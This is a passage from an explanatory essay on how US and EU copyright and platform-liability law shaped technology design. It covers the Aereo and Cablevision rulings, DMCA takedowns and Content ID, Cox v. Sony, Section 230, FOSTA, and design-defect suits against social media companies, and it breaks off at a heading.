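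Television companies sued Cablevision in May 2006 and won in the trial court, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the decision in August 2008. According to *We (Still) Need to Talk About Aereo* (Giblin and Ginsburg, 2014), the court reasoned that customers made the recordings, since they chose the programmes and Cablevision's equipment responded automatically. It also found that the transmissions were not public performances, because each customer had a separate copy that could be played only to them. The ruling covered only direct liability, because the two sides had agreed to leave secondary liability and fair use out of the case.

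Aereo, a start-up that launched in 2012, applied the same reasoning to live television. It built arrays of roughly dime-sized antennas. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo's server assigned that person an antenna, tuned it to the channel and began a new recording in a new folder. The subscriber could watch the recording on a phone or computer while it was still being made, so the broadcast was almost live. Aereo discarded the recording afterwards unless the subscriber wanted to keep it. It argued that it was only renting out equipment that people could lawfully have used on their own roofs.

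The table compares this design with an ordinary one when 10,000 people watch the same programme, assuming each recording takes up 2 gigabytes.

| | One shared copy | One copy per viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Antennas | 1 | 10,000 |
| Recordings | 1 | 10,000 |
| Storage | 2 gigabytes | 20,000 gigabytes |
| Streams sent to viewers | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Aereo's design wasted equipment on reception and storage, but not on delivery, because any service that lets people pause and rewind has to send each viewer a separate stream. Aereo reduced the waste a little by having subscribers take turns with most of the antennas, so it needed only enough for the people using the service at the same moment. But it seems to have made three recordings for each viewer, at different qualities to suit different connections. If so, 10,000 viewers would require 30,000 recordings, while a shared system would need three.

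Judges noticed that the extra hardware did nothing for viewers. Bridy (2015), in *Aereo*, reports that Chief Justice John Roberts told Aereo's lawyer there was "no technological reason" for the antennas except to get around copyright. In an appeals court dissent, Judge Denny Chin, who had ruled against Cablevision at trial, called Aereo's system "a Rube Goldberg-like contrivance," referring to the absurdly complicated machines in Goldberg's cartoons.

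Law professor Dan Burk defended this kind of engineering. Companies often invent around a rival's patent, and Burk thought that designing around copyright might likewise produce new ways of delivering programmes, which established broadcasters had little reason to develop. Giblin and Ginsburg worried that a victory for Aereo would encourage more companies to build inefficient systems for legal reasons. Burk's argument fits Aereo's service better than its equipment, because many viewers wanted broadcast television on their phones, but one good antenna would have given them the same pictures.

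### Why Aereo lost

The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three in June 2014. It held that Aereo itself was performing the programmes, and performing them to the public, even though each stream came from a separate copy. The majority relied heavily on Aereo's resemblance to a cable company, reasoning that Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called "guilt by resemblance". Aereo pointed out that a cable system sends every channel to its subscribers all the time, whereas its own equipment did nothing until someone chose a programme. The majority did not think this difference important enough.

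In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court held that cable companies could relay broadcasts without permission, because they were more like viewers than broadcasters. Congress overturned those decisions in 1976, but gave cable companies a compulsory licence, which let them carry the broadcasts for a fee without negotiating with every copyright owner.

Aereo asked for the same licence because the Court had found it so similar to cable. The Copyright Office declined to process its request, citing an earlier ruling that internet services did not qualify. Bridy points out that the broadcasters had wanted Aereo to be treated as enough like cable to owe payment, but not enough to pay the lower statutory rate. A trial judge ordered Aereo to stop its near-live service in October 2014, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

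The justices had reason to keep the ruling narrow. If separate copies always made a transmission private, any company able to afford the storage could stream films without a licence. If they never did, a storage service such as Dropbox might need a licence whenever two customers played their own copies of the same song. The majority avoided both results by focusing on the similarity to cable. It did not overturn the Cablevision decision, but it gave engineers no clear test to design for.

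### What investors did after the Cablevision ruling

Any company that stored customers' files could benefit from the Cablevision ruling, since some of those files were bound to be copyrighted. Investors had their own reason to care, because record companies had sued Napster's backers, who settled in 2006 and 2007 for a total of more than $100 million, by one estimate.

Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, tried to measure how much the ruling increased venture capital for cloud computing. They identified 243 cloud companies that had received such funding and compared investment in the US with investment in the EU, where the ruling did not apply. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they assumed that investment in the two places would have followed parallel trends without the ruling, and attributed any extra growth in the US to the ruling.

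Average quarterly investment in US cloud companies rose 41%, from $131.0 million in the two and a half years before the ruling to $184.7 million in the two and a half years after it. In the EU it rose 27%, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. Lerner and Rafert also found that cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology grew by about 2.6 percentage points more in the US than in the EU. They estimate the extra investment at $728 million to $1.3 billion over the two and a half years, depending on the model. They attribute the extra investment partly to court rulings in France and Germany that went against similar recording services.

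Several checks support a link with the ruling. Internet companies in general did not show the same increase. The increase was clear for companies that rent out storage and computing power, but not for those that sell ready-made software, which are less likely to hold copyrighted files. Cloud companies' share prices also rose by a little over 1% more than expected in the two days around the decision.

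The dollar figures are much less certain. The main comparison has only 40 observations, one for each region in each of 20 quarters, and the EU figures are so small that a single large deal could change them noticeably. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the entire $537 million increase in US cloud investment over the ten quarters. That can be right only if US investment would otherwise have fallen, to roughly $112 million a quarter. Such a fall is possible, since the period included the financial crisis, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

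According to the model, a 2008 Paris court ruling that stopped the online recorder Wizzgo reduced venture capital investment in French cloud companies, even though that investment rose afterwards. The French companies in the sample received none from 2006 to 2008 and about $0.45 million a quarter in the next two years. The estimated effect was negative because investment elsewhere in the EU had grown faster.

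The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, helped pay for the research, including a version from 2011, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Lerner and Rafert also acknowledge that they could not measure investment by large companies or any loss to the people who make programmes and music. The study makes it plausible that legal certainty attracted money to cloud storage, but it can't establish how much.

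### How long the designs lasted

Napster's partly centralised design survived for about 20 months before the appeals court ruled against it. FastTrack had around four and a half years between its creation and the Supreme Court's decision against Grokster, and Aereo had a little over two years. Even a design that eventually lost in court could therefore give a company time to attract millions of users, though none of the three led to a lasting business.

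Cablevision did better with much the same legal argument as Aereo. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case against it in 2009, and the legal basis for its recorder survived Aereo's loss. One likely reason is that Cablevision was already paying to carry the channels and was only offering its customers a new place to keep their recordings, whereas Aereo paid the broadcasters nothing and competed with companies that paid them. The law that required cable companies to pay for broadcasts came eight years after their first Supreme Court victory and gave them a licence they could afford.

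Software without an owner was harder to stop than any company. By 2003 nobody had sued a developer simply for working on Gnutella, and shutting down one company that distributed Gnutella software would not have shut down the network. The legal rules also lasted, and the Supreme Court kept its inducement test when it ruled for Cox in 2026.

Many listeners went back to services run by a company. Breyer cited a survey in which the share of music and video downloaders who had used paid services rose from 24% to 43% in a year, while the share using free file-sharing networks fell from 58% to 41%. A licensed online shop has no legal reason to spread its catalogue across its customers' computers, and can run a central index as Napster did.

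That return to central servers suggests that liability was one cause of the decentralised designs, but they also had practical advantages. Sharing files directly saves the cost of servers and keeps a network running when one computer fails, which is why universities and government agencies also used it. Aereo's antennas are much better evidence that a legal rule can determine a design, because there was no engineering reason to install thousands of them when one would have been enough.

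## What did the copyright safe harbour lead online services to build?

In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, Congress listed what companies that host other people's files must do to avoid paying for their users' infringement. This gave them clearer guidance than the programmers behind Gnutella and Aereo had, who had to guess which designs a court would accept. The Congressional Research Service describes the list as part of a compromise between copyright owners, who feared mass copying online, and internet companies, who feared that uncertainty about liability would stifle new technology.

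### The conditions as a specification

The conditions are almost a list of features for engineers to build. A host needs an address where copyright owners can send notices, a way to remove material promptly, a procedure for uploaders who object, and a record of complaints against each account so that it can close those of repeat infringers. It must act even without a notice when an infringement is obvious, which Mass Law Blog calls "red flag" knowledge, but it does not have to look for infringement.

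Companies that only carry data, as Cox does, have fewer requirements to meet. They store nothing that they could take down, so their main task is to adopt and reasonably carry out a policy on repeat infringers. The statute, quoted in Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*, requires providers to end repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". It doesn't specify how many complaints make someone a repeat infringer, so each provider had to choose its own number.

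Meeting the safe harbour's conditions is optional. A service that ignores them breaks no law by doing so, and a copyright owner who sues it still has to prove that it is liable. Most large networks, social media companies and internet providers relied on the safe harbour anyway, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Federal Jury Slams Cox Communications with $1 Billion Verdict for Copyright Infringement*.

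### One notice from start to finish

Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on a travel blog. She sends the blog's host a notice that identifies the picture, gives its web address and says she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She also declares, under penalty of perjury, that she is entitled to act for the copyright owner. The host removes the picture and tells the blogger.

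The blogger thinks the use was fair, because the post was a review of the photograph, and sends a counter-notice. This must include the blogger's name and address and the blogger's agreement that a federal court may hear the dispute. The host passes it on to the photographer. The host must put the picture back between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the photographer tells it she has sued.

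The host never has to decide who is right, so the procedure is cheap to run and easy to automate. But the blogger loses the picture for at least two weeks, even if the photographer never had a case. That delay does little harm to a holiday post, but a clip about next week's election would not return until after the vote.

Most uploaders never object to a removal. In 2025, YouTube uploaders sent a little over 267,000 counter-notices, contesting 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners obtained through the site's standard web form, according to *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, from the piracy news site TorrentFreak. Some of the other uploaders had surely infringed, but others may not have known that they could object, or may not have wanted to give their home address to someone who was threatening them.

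### Why hosts remove too much

The statute protects a host from claims by its own users if it removes material in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure, so a host that wrongly removes material risks little more than annoying a customer. If it ignores a valid notice, however, it can lose the safe harbour for that material.

Let *q* be the chance that a notice is valid, *c* the cost to the host of a wrongful removal, and *L* the expected cost of ignoring a valid notice. Removing the material costs (1 − *q*)*c* on average, and leaving it up costs *qL*. The host therefore saves money by removing it whenever

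*q* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Suppose a wrongful removal costs $10 in lost business and ignoring a valid notice costs $750, the ordinary minimum award for one work. The threshold is then 1.3%, so the host minimizes its expected cost by removing the material even if it is 98% sure that the notice is wrong. If only one ignored notice in ten led to an award, *L* would be $75 and the threshold about 12%, and the host would still remove a great deal of lawful material. Checking notices also takes staff time, which strengthens the case for removing everything that draws one.

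People who send notices don't risk much either. The statute lets a victim sue a sender who knowingly misrepresents an infringement, but not one who makes an honest mistake, and few bloggers would pay a lawyer to prove that the sender knew the claim was false.

The best-known evidence on how often notices are wrong comes from Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), which examined two sets of notices. The study also included interviews with copyright owners, enforcement contractors and others who use the system (WILMap, *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo*, 2016). One set consisted of notices to Google's web search, mostly from automated senders. More than 28% of the requests in that set were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. Nearly 5% did not point to the supposedly infringing content, and another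 24% raised other doubts, including possible fair use.

The second set came from smaller senders, and 72% of its notices were questionable. One person sent more than half of the set, and all of her notices were problematic. Excluding them, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* still found 36.8% questionable. Many notices in the set targeted blogs, social media and personal websites. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* reports that automated senders mostly had trouble identifying the works, whereas small senders more often had a weak claim. Better matching software would help with the automated errors but not with notices from people who misunderstand copyright.

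Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google helped to pay for the research and that most of the notices went to Google. The objection has some force, since Google wanted looser obligations and its mix of notices may not resemble a small host's. The researchers also called a notice "questionable" if they saw a reason to doubt it, so a court might still have accepted some of those claims. The samples show that a host that obeys every notice will remove a good deal of lawful material, but because they don't record what services removed, they can't show how many hosts obey every notice.

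Some services can afford staff to check removal requests. TorrentFreak reports that YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the requests sent through its web form in 2025 to be probably false claims of ownership. A small forum with one volunteer moderator has no review team and, given the arithmetic above, little reason to form one.

### Why YouTube went further than the law required

Notice and takedown works badly for owners of popular material because they have to find every copy themselves, and someone can upload the same clip again the next day. In 2007 Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube for $1 billion, and record companies had also threatened to sue. YouTube launched Content ID that year.

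A copyright owner gives Content ID a reference copy of a song or film. The software converts it into a fingerprint, a compact numerical description of its sound or images, and compares every new upload with the fingerprints in its database. If it finds a match, it applies the owner's chosen rule. The owner can block the video, track its audience, or monetise it by collecting a share of the advertising revenue, and can choose different rules for different countries. The software can recognise a melody as well as a recording, so a video with a song in the background may attract claims from both the record company and the music publisher.

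The safe harbour did not require any of this. A trial judge ruled in 2010 that the safe harbour protected YouTube from Viacom's claims, and ruled the same way in 2013 after an appeals court sent part of the case back. YouTube might have won without a filter, but it could not have known that in 2007, with $1 billion at stake. It also needed licences from the companies that were threatening it, and a tool that paid them made those negotiations easier.

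The payments have since become a large business. By the end of 2024 owners had received more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID, and in 2025 they chose to monetise over 90% of the videos they claimed. YouTube keeps part of the revenue, which it would lose if it took the videos down. A wedding video with a pop song in it can stay online because the song's owner earns something from it. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) points out that automated enforcement can make platforms more hospitable to some kinds of user content, but warns that it may place an undue burden on fair use.

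TorrentFreak's account of YouTube's figures for 2025 shows how few claims meet any resistance:

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Disputes from uploaders | 12,840,608 (0.51% of claims) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | about 8.7 million (67.42% of disputes) |
| Claims in which the owner had to sue or give up | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 107 |

Only 4,454 owners made all these claims, an average of about 560,000 each. YouTube restricts access to Content ID because a careless or dishonest owner could do damage with it. Everyone else has to use less powerful tools.

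The 0.51% is the share of claims that uploaders disputed, not the share that were wrong. Uploaders won about two-thirds of their disputes, so owners lost or abandoned at least 0.35% of all claims. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim also expires if the owner fails to respond within 30 days, so the 0.35% may include some valid claims.

Many more mistakes may go undisputed. EFF, the digital rights group, says creators are afraid to dispute claims because they might lose their channels. A Content ID claim usually affects only the video, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. But if the creator disputes it, an owner who persists can file a legal removal request, which puts a copyright strike on the channel, and YouTube can close a channel with three strikes under its policy on repeat infringers. Congress made such a policy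 a condition of the safe harbour in 1998, and that condition discourages people from correcting errors in Content ID, a private system the law doesn't require.

Better fingerprints would not solve this, because a fingerprint can show that two recordings match, but not whether the person who registered the song owns it or whether the uploader was quoting it in a review. *Out of Tune?*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, tested Content ID by privately uploading several thousand videos. It found the technology advanced and criticised the institutional arrangements around it.

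### Cox as a test of lock-in

Internet providers benefited much less than YouTube from their copyright systems, because closing an account lost them a paying customer and gained them only legal protection. Cox tried to keep both the customers and the protection. It had a thirteen-strike policy but reset each subscriber's count of complaints every six months, according to IPWatchdog's *No DMCA safe harbor for Cox's 13-strike policy for terminating repeat infringers* (2018). In 2011 it also blacklisted Rightscorp, a company that sent notices for copyright owners, because the notices included settlement offers to subscribers. Cox deleted or ignored millions of these notices. The Fourth Circuit held in 2018 that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and so had lost the safe harbour.

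Sony and other record companies sued Cox the same year over a period that this ruling covered, so Cox could not use the safe harbour against them. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. The verdict gave other providers a strong reason to disconnect people quickly. *Sony tells SCOTUS that people accused of piracy aren't "innocent grandmothers"* reports Solicitor General John Sauer's warning to the Supreme Court that providers might cut subscribers off after a single notice. Since a household usually shares one connection, that would punish everyone in it for one person's downloads.

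A little evidence suggests that Cox became stricter. In July 2020 a former customer said Cox had imposed a six-month ban after several complaints, according to TorrentFreak's *ISP Cox Hands Six Month Internet Ban to Alleged Repeat Infringer*. One customer's story can't establish a trend, and Cox had occasionally ended accounts before the verdict.

The Supreme Court's ruling for Cox on 25 March 2026 limited contributory infringement to inducement and services tailored to infringement. The record companies had argued that this limit would leave the safe harbour with no effect, since providers would have nothing to be protected from. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, replied that the safe harbour is only a defence and does not create liability.

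Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this upset the balance Congress had struck, which is why she warned that providers now have little reason to keep meeting the conditions. At oral argument, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked Cox's lawyer why the company would bother to send notices to subscribers if it won. He answered that Cox was a good corporate citizen, and acknowledged that it would face no risk of liability.

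The legal threat to ordinary internet providers shrank quickly. Within a month, record companies had dropped suits against Verizon and Altice, with more than $2.6 billion and $1.6 billion at stake respectively, and they cannot refile them, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon*. The Supreme Court also threw out a $46.7 million verdict against Grande, another provider. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that RCN, Grande's sister company, told a court later in the year that copyright owners had dismissed every other such suit against a US provider.

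The Cox ruling did not help Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian host that had advertised "DMCA Ignored" services. A Seattle judge refused to cancel a $42 million judgment against it, according to Van der Sar in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*.

How providers have applied their policies is much harder to discover. They are reluctant to say how many notices they forward, as TorrentFreak's *Six Strikes Piracy Scheme May Be Dead* noted years before the ruling, and public data on account closures since March 2026 are lacking. Most of the available commentary is advice or prediction. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most services to keep following the DMCA for extra protection. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not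 Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, does not expect a "material shift" in enforcement. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, insists that providers' commitments have not changed. They may all be right, but lawyers tend to recommend caution, and providers' commitments don't show how many accounts they have closed.

Future evidence of lock-in could easily be misread, as an earlier episode shows. Large US internet providers once ran a voluntary "six strikes" warning scheme with copyright owners, and subscribers kept receiving warnings after it ended in 2017. Providers still faced possible liability at the time, so they had an ordinary legal reason to keep sending warnings, and the continued warnings don't by themselves show lock-in.

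The Cox ruling removes much of that reason for internet providers, but not for hosts. Providers charge a flat monthly fee whatever their subscribers download, and the Fourth Circuit had held that such a fee was not a direct profit from infringement. A video site that sells advertising beside pirated clips can't rely on that argument so easily, and it can stop the infringement by deleting a file, so it still has a use for the safe harbour. Hosts may therefore keep processing notices even without lock-in, and a better test of lock-in is how many accounts internet providers close per thousand notices they receive.

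The incentives alone suggest that providers will keep forwarding notices, which costs little with software, and close fewer accounts. They may hesitate to close fewer, though, because Congress could change the law again. *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, told senators in May 2026 that the ruling had left "a bit of a hole in the law". A provider that stopped enforcing its policy would strengthen the case for new legislation.

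Perlmutter (2026), in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, asked Congress to let courts order providers to block foreign piracy sites without deciding whether the providers are liable. Members of both chambers have introduced related bills, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Under such orders, providers would have to build blocking systems whether or not they risked damages.

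### Europe makes the filter close to compulsory

The European Union moved in the opposite direction with Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive, which treats large sharing platforms as making their users' uploads available to the public themselves. Platforms are directly liable unless they have a licence or can show they made their best efforts to get one. They must also make their best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified, remove infringing material after a notice, and stop it from coming back. Young companies with small revenues have lighter duties.

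The directive does not mention fingerprinting, but a platform with millions of uploads probably could not keep out particular songs without it. Thousands of people marched against the plan in the spring of 2019, and critics said it would force platforms to filter automatically (Dergacheva, 2023, *Mandate to overblock*). The final text forbids platforms to block lawful uploads, such as parodies and quotations, and gives users a right to complain and have a person review the decision. In 2022 the EU's highest court upheld Article 17, on the understanding that a filter must be able to adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material.

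Those safeguards help only people who are willing to upload something and argue about it afterwards. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed social media creators and found that most censored themselves, avoided certain material or altered their work before posting. They feared penalties from the platforms and felt unable to use the appeal procedures. Counts of blocked videos omit any that creators decided not to make for these reasons.

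Content ID is twelve years older than Article 17, so the article can't have caused it. YouTube's first transparency report covered the first half of 2021, when automated claims were already routine. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* points out that this was before most member states had put the directive into national law. The directive turned one company's response to American lawsuits into something close to a legal standard for its competitors. YouTube says on its transparency pages that it has spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on its copyright tools. It would still need most of those tools to operate in Europe even if it faced no risk of lawsuits from American copyright owners.

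## How did Section 230 shape moderation and the design of platforms?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American platforms immunity from defamation and most other claims over what users post, so they don't need a notice-and-takedown system for those claims like the one for copyright. Congress passed it after two court rulings had made it safer for an online service to ignore its users' posts than to review them.

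### Why reviewing posts was a legal risk

CompuServe, an early online service, carried a newsletter called *Rumorville* in its journalism forum. An outside company ran the forum, and CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it appeared. A competitor sued over statements it considered defamatory. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc*, Judge Leisure (1991) ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a library, bookshop or newsstand that can't check everything it carries. According to an early article published by EFF, the ruling left open the hard question of what duty an operator has once it knows about a defamatory post.

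Prodigy, a rival with at least two million subscribers, marketed itself to families. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete posts that broke its rules. In 1994 a user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired", and the firm sued. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Ain (1995) held that moderating its boards made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, although Prodigy said it could not review 60,000 messages a day by hand. The user had also predicted that the firm's president would turn out to be a criminal, and the president later pleaded guilty to fraud, so a moderator worried about lawsuits would have deleted a useful warning.

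Ain said he fully agreed with the CompuServe decision and that Prodigy had brought the extra liability on itself. He did not expect other services to stop moderating, because he thought the market would pay for a cleaner service, which would cover the extra risk.

That was plausible only if the risk was small. Suppose one Prodigy message in a million was defamatory, got past the reviewers and cost the company $100,000. About 22 such messages a year would have cost $2.2 million, or $1.10 per subscriber, which families might well have paid. If ten messages in a million had cost $1 million each, the yearly cost would have been about $110 per subscriber. A competitor that reviewed nothing would have owed nothing for messages it had no reason to know about.

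### What the two protections cover

Section 230 protects online services both when they carry other people's material and when they remove it. Under *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996), nobody may treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A service is also not liable for restricting, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Congress wanted to remove disincentives to develop blocking and filtering tools, according to the official text on govinfo.

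Suppose a customer writes on Yelp that a restaurant has rats. The restaurant can sue the customer for defamation, but Section 230 protects Yelp from liability for carrying the review or for deleting it in good faith. This immunity does not cover Yelp's own statements, federal crimes or copyright, so hosts still need the copyright safe harbour.

In 1997 the Fourth Circuit settled the question that the CompuServe ruling had left open, holding that AOL was immune from liability for a user's posts even after it knew about them. The anonymous user had advertised T-shirts with offensive jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and complained to AOL, which he said was too slow to remove the posts. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would tend to delete whatever anyone complained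 about.

Section 230's protection for hosting users' posts let companies publish them instantly, without anyone reading them first. It also made ranking and recommending posts legally safer, because courts mostly treated arranging other people's posts as part of publishing them. In 2019, for example, the Second Circuit held that Section 230 covered Facebook's recommendations.

Large moderation teams and automated classifiers (programs that sort posts into categories such as spam or harassment) are workable only if many mistakes are tolerated. A classifier that checks a billion posts and gets 0.1% of them wrong makes a million errors. Without Section 230's immunity, each error could lead to a lawsuit, whether the classifier left up a post that injured someone or deleted one that its author had every right to publish.

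Section 230's clause on good-faith removal may matter less than it appears to. Judges have often dismissed suits over deleted posts under the clause that protects services for carrying other people's material. Platforms can also rely on their terms of service and on the First Amendment, which protects editorial choices. Section 230 probably helped moderators more by ensuring that reviewing some posts no longer made a service liable for all the others.

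### How much moderation owes to the immunity

Section 230 reduces the legal risk of moderating but doesn't require platforms to do it, so they must have other reasons to moderate. Prodigy was already screening messages in 1990, six years before Section 230 became law. Justice Ain, the judge in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy, presumed that it did so partly to attract families.

Advertisers have also pushed platforms to moderate more. In March 2017, large companies suspended their advertising on YouTube after learning that their ads had appeared beside extremist videos. YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could earn money, and in December it announced plans to have more than 10,000 people addressing harmful content. Twitter cut its moderation staff after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Many advertisers left, and Musk said the following July that advertising revenue had fallen by about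 half. Section 230 protected both companies throughout, so it can't explain why YouTube moderated more and Twitter less.

European law provides a rough comparison. Hosts there have never had an immunity as broad as Section 230's and can become liable for illegal material once they know about it, yet they also moderate. In 2017 Germany went further and required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Facebook had more than 1,200 moderators in Germany by 2018. It would have employed some of them anyway, since it needs people who read German, but the threat of fines gave it a strong reason to hire more.

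Without Section 230, American platforms would very probably still moderate, but differently. Under European rules, a platform can become liable if it doesn't act soon after a complaint, which encourages quick deletion. Section 230 lets platforms decide which complaints deserve attention, and some have used that freedom to ignore serious ones.

### What closed when Congress narrowed the immunity

In 2018 Congress made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA. The act made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also allowed some state prosecutions and lawsuits by trafficking victims that Section 230 would otherwise have blocked.

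Craigslist closed its American personals section within two days of the Senate vote, before the president had signed the bill. It removed listings from people looking for a relationship as well as those for casual sex, and said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts the same week. The evidence that the law caused the change is unusually good, because the timing was close and Craigslist gave the law as its reason. The personals were free, so even a small chance of prosecution outweighed the section's revenue.

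Backpage, the best-known site for sex advertisements, is a weaker example of FOSTA's effect because federal agents seized it five days before FOSTA became law. They could do this because Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal cases.

Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the new crime at first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that the Justice Department had brought one case under it, in June 2020. Officials said that the law was new and that older statutes had worked well. The auditors also found that sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence.

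The closures therefore did not depend on frequent prosecutions. Craigslist had to consider how a prosecutor might read the words "promote or facilitate", which were unclear. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington read them narrowly, as covering only aiding and abetting prostitution, but Craigslist did not bring the personals back. That looks like lock-in, although dating apps had taken over much of the demand.

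### Suing over a feature instead of a post

Section 230 blocks a claim only if the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and someone else supplied the material. Defendants such as Facebook and Snap easily meet the first condition, so plaintiffs have argued either that they are suing over something other than publishing or that the platform itself supplied the harmful material.

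The parents in *Lemmon v. Snap* argued that they were suing over a product. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. The parents alleged that many young users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this.

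A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in May 2021. The court reasoned that a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from its role as a publisher. Snap could have met that duty without monitoring or changing anything its users posted. The danger arose while users were driving, whether or not anyone saw the picture.

Snap removed the filter the following month and said that few people still used it. It had kept the filter through years of criticism and earlier lawsuits, so the ruling probably influenced the decision, but an unpopular filter was also easy to give up. According to OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026), Snap settled the case in 2023.

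In August 2024, the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendation of a video was its own expression, which Section 230 does not protect, even though a stranger had made the video. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, had died in 2021 after TikTok's personalised feed showed her the video, which featured a dangerous choking challenge. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision from the month before, which treated the way platforms compile their feeds as expression protected by the First Amendment. The Second Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's recommendations.

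The reasoning in Anderson brings back part of Prodigy's problem, because the more carefully a platform selects what people see, the more readily a court can treat the selection as the platform's own speech. The Third Circuit suggested that TikTok might have had a better defence if Nylah had found the video through its search function. An engineer who wanted to reduce the legal risk could show posts chronologically and let people search for the rest. But a chronological feed can't move dangerous videos down the list, so this design might reduce the company's legal risk without making children any safer.

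### The Los Angeles verdict

By 2026, thousands of people, school districts and governments were suing social media companies over features they said kept children using the apps compulsively. The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian. According to Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed them for depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to the bottom of a feed, and autoplay, which starts the next video by itself. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* describes this focus as a way to sidestep Section 230.

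On 25 March the jury found both Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. According to Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jurors found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, knew or should have known of the danger to minors, and had failed to warn adequately. They also found that both the negligence and the failure to warn adequately were substantial factors in harming K.G.M.

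The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the total to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30% to Google ($1.8 million). These amounts are small for companies of their size, but if 3,000 similar cases ended the same way, Meta's share would be $12.6 billion.

Meta asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. had become addicted to other people's posts and videos, not to the platforms themselves (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl refused on 9 June. In Kuhl's view, Section 230 does not address design choices, and she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of what K.G.M. viewed there.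 She made a similar finding about YouTube (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*).

Meta's argument is stronger than Snap's was, because Snap's speed filter was dangerous before anyone looked at a post, whereas infinite scroll would hardly hold anyone's attention without posts in the feed. K.G.M.'s lawyers could answer that a casino's layout can encourage compulsive gambling even though it needs games to do it. Meta filed its appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too. According to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, one likely issue is whether Section 230 extends to recommendation algorithms. Lawyers have also made the same kind of claim about AI chatbots, as Stan reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

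### The redesign that followed

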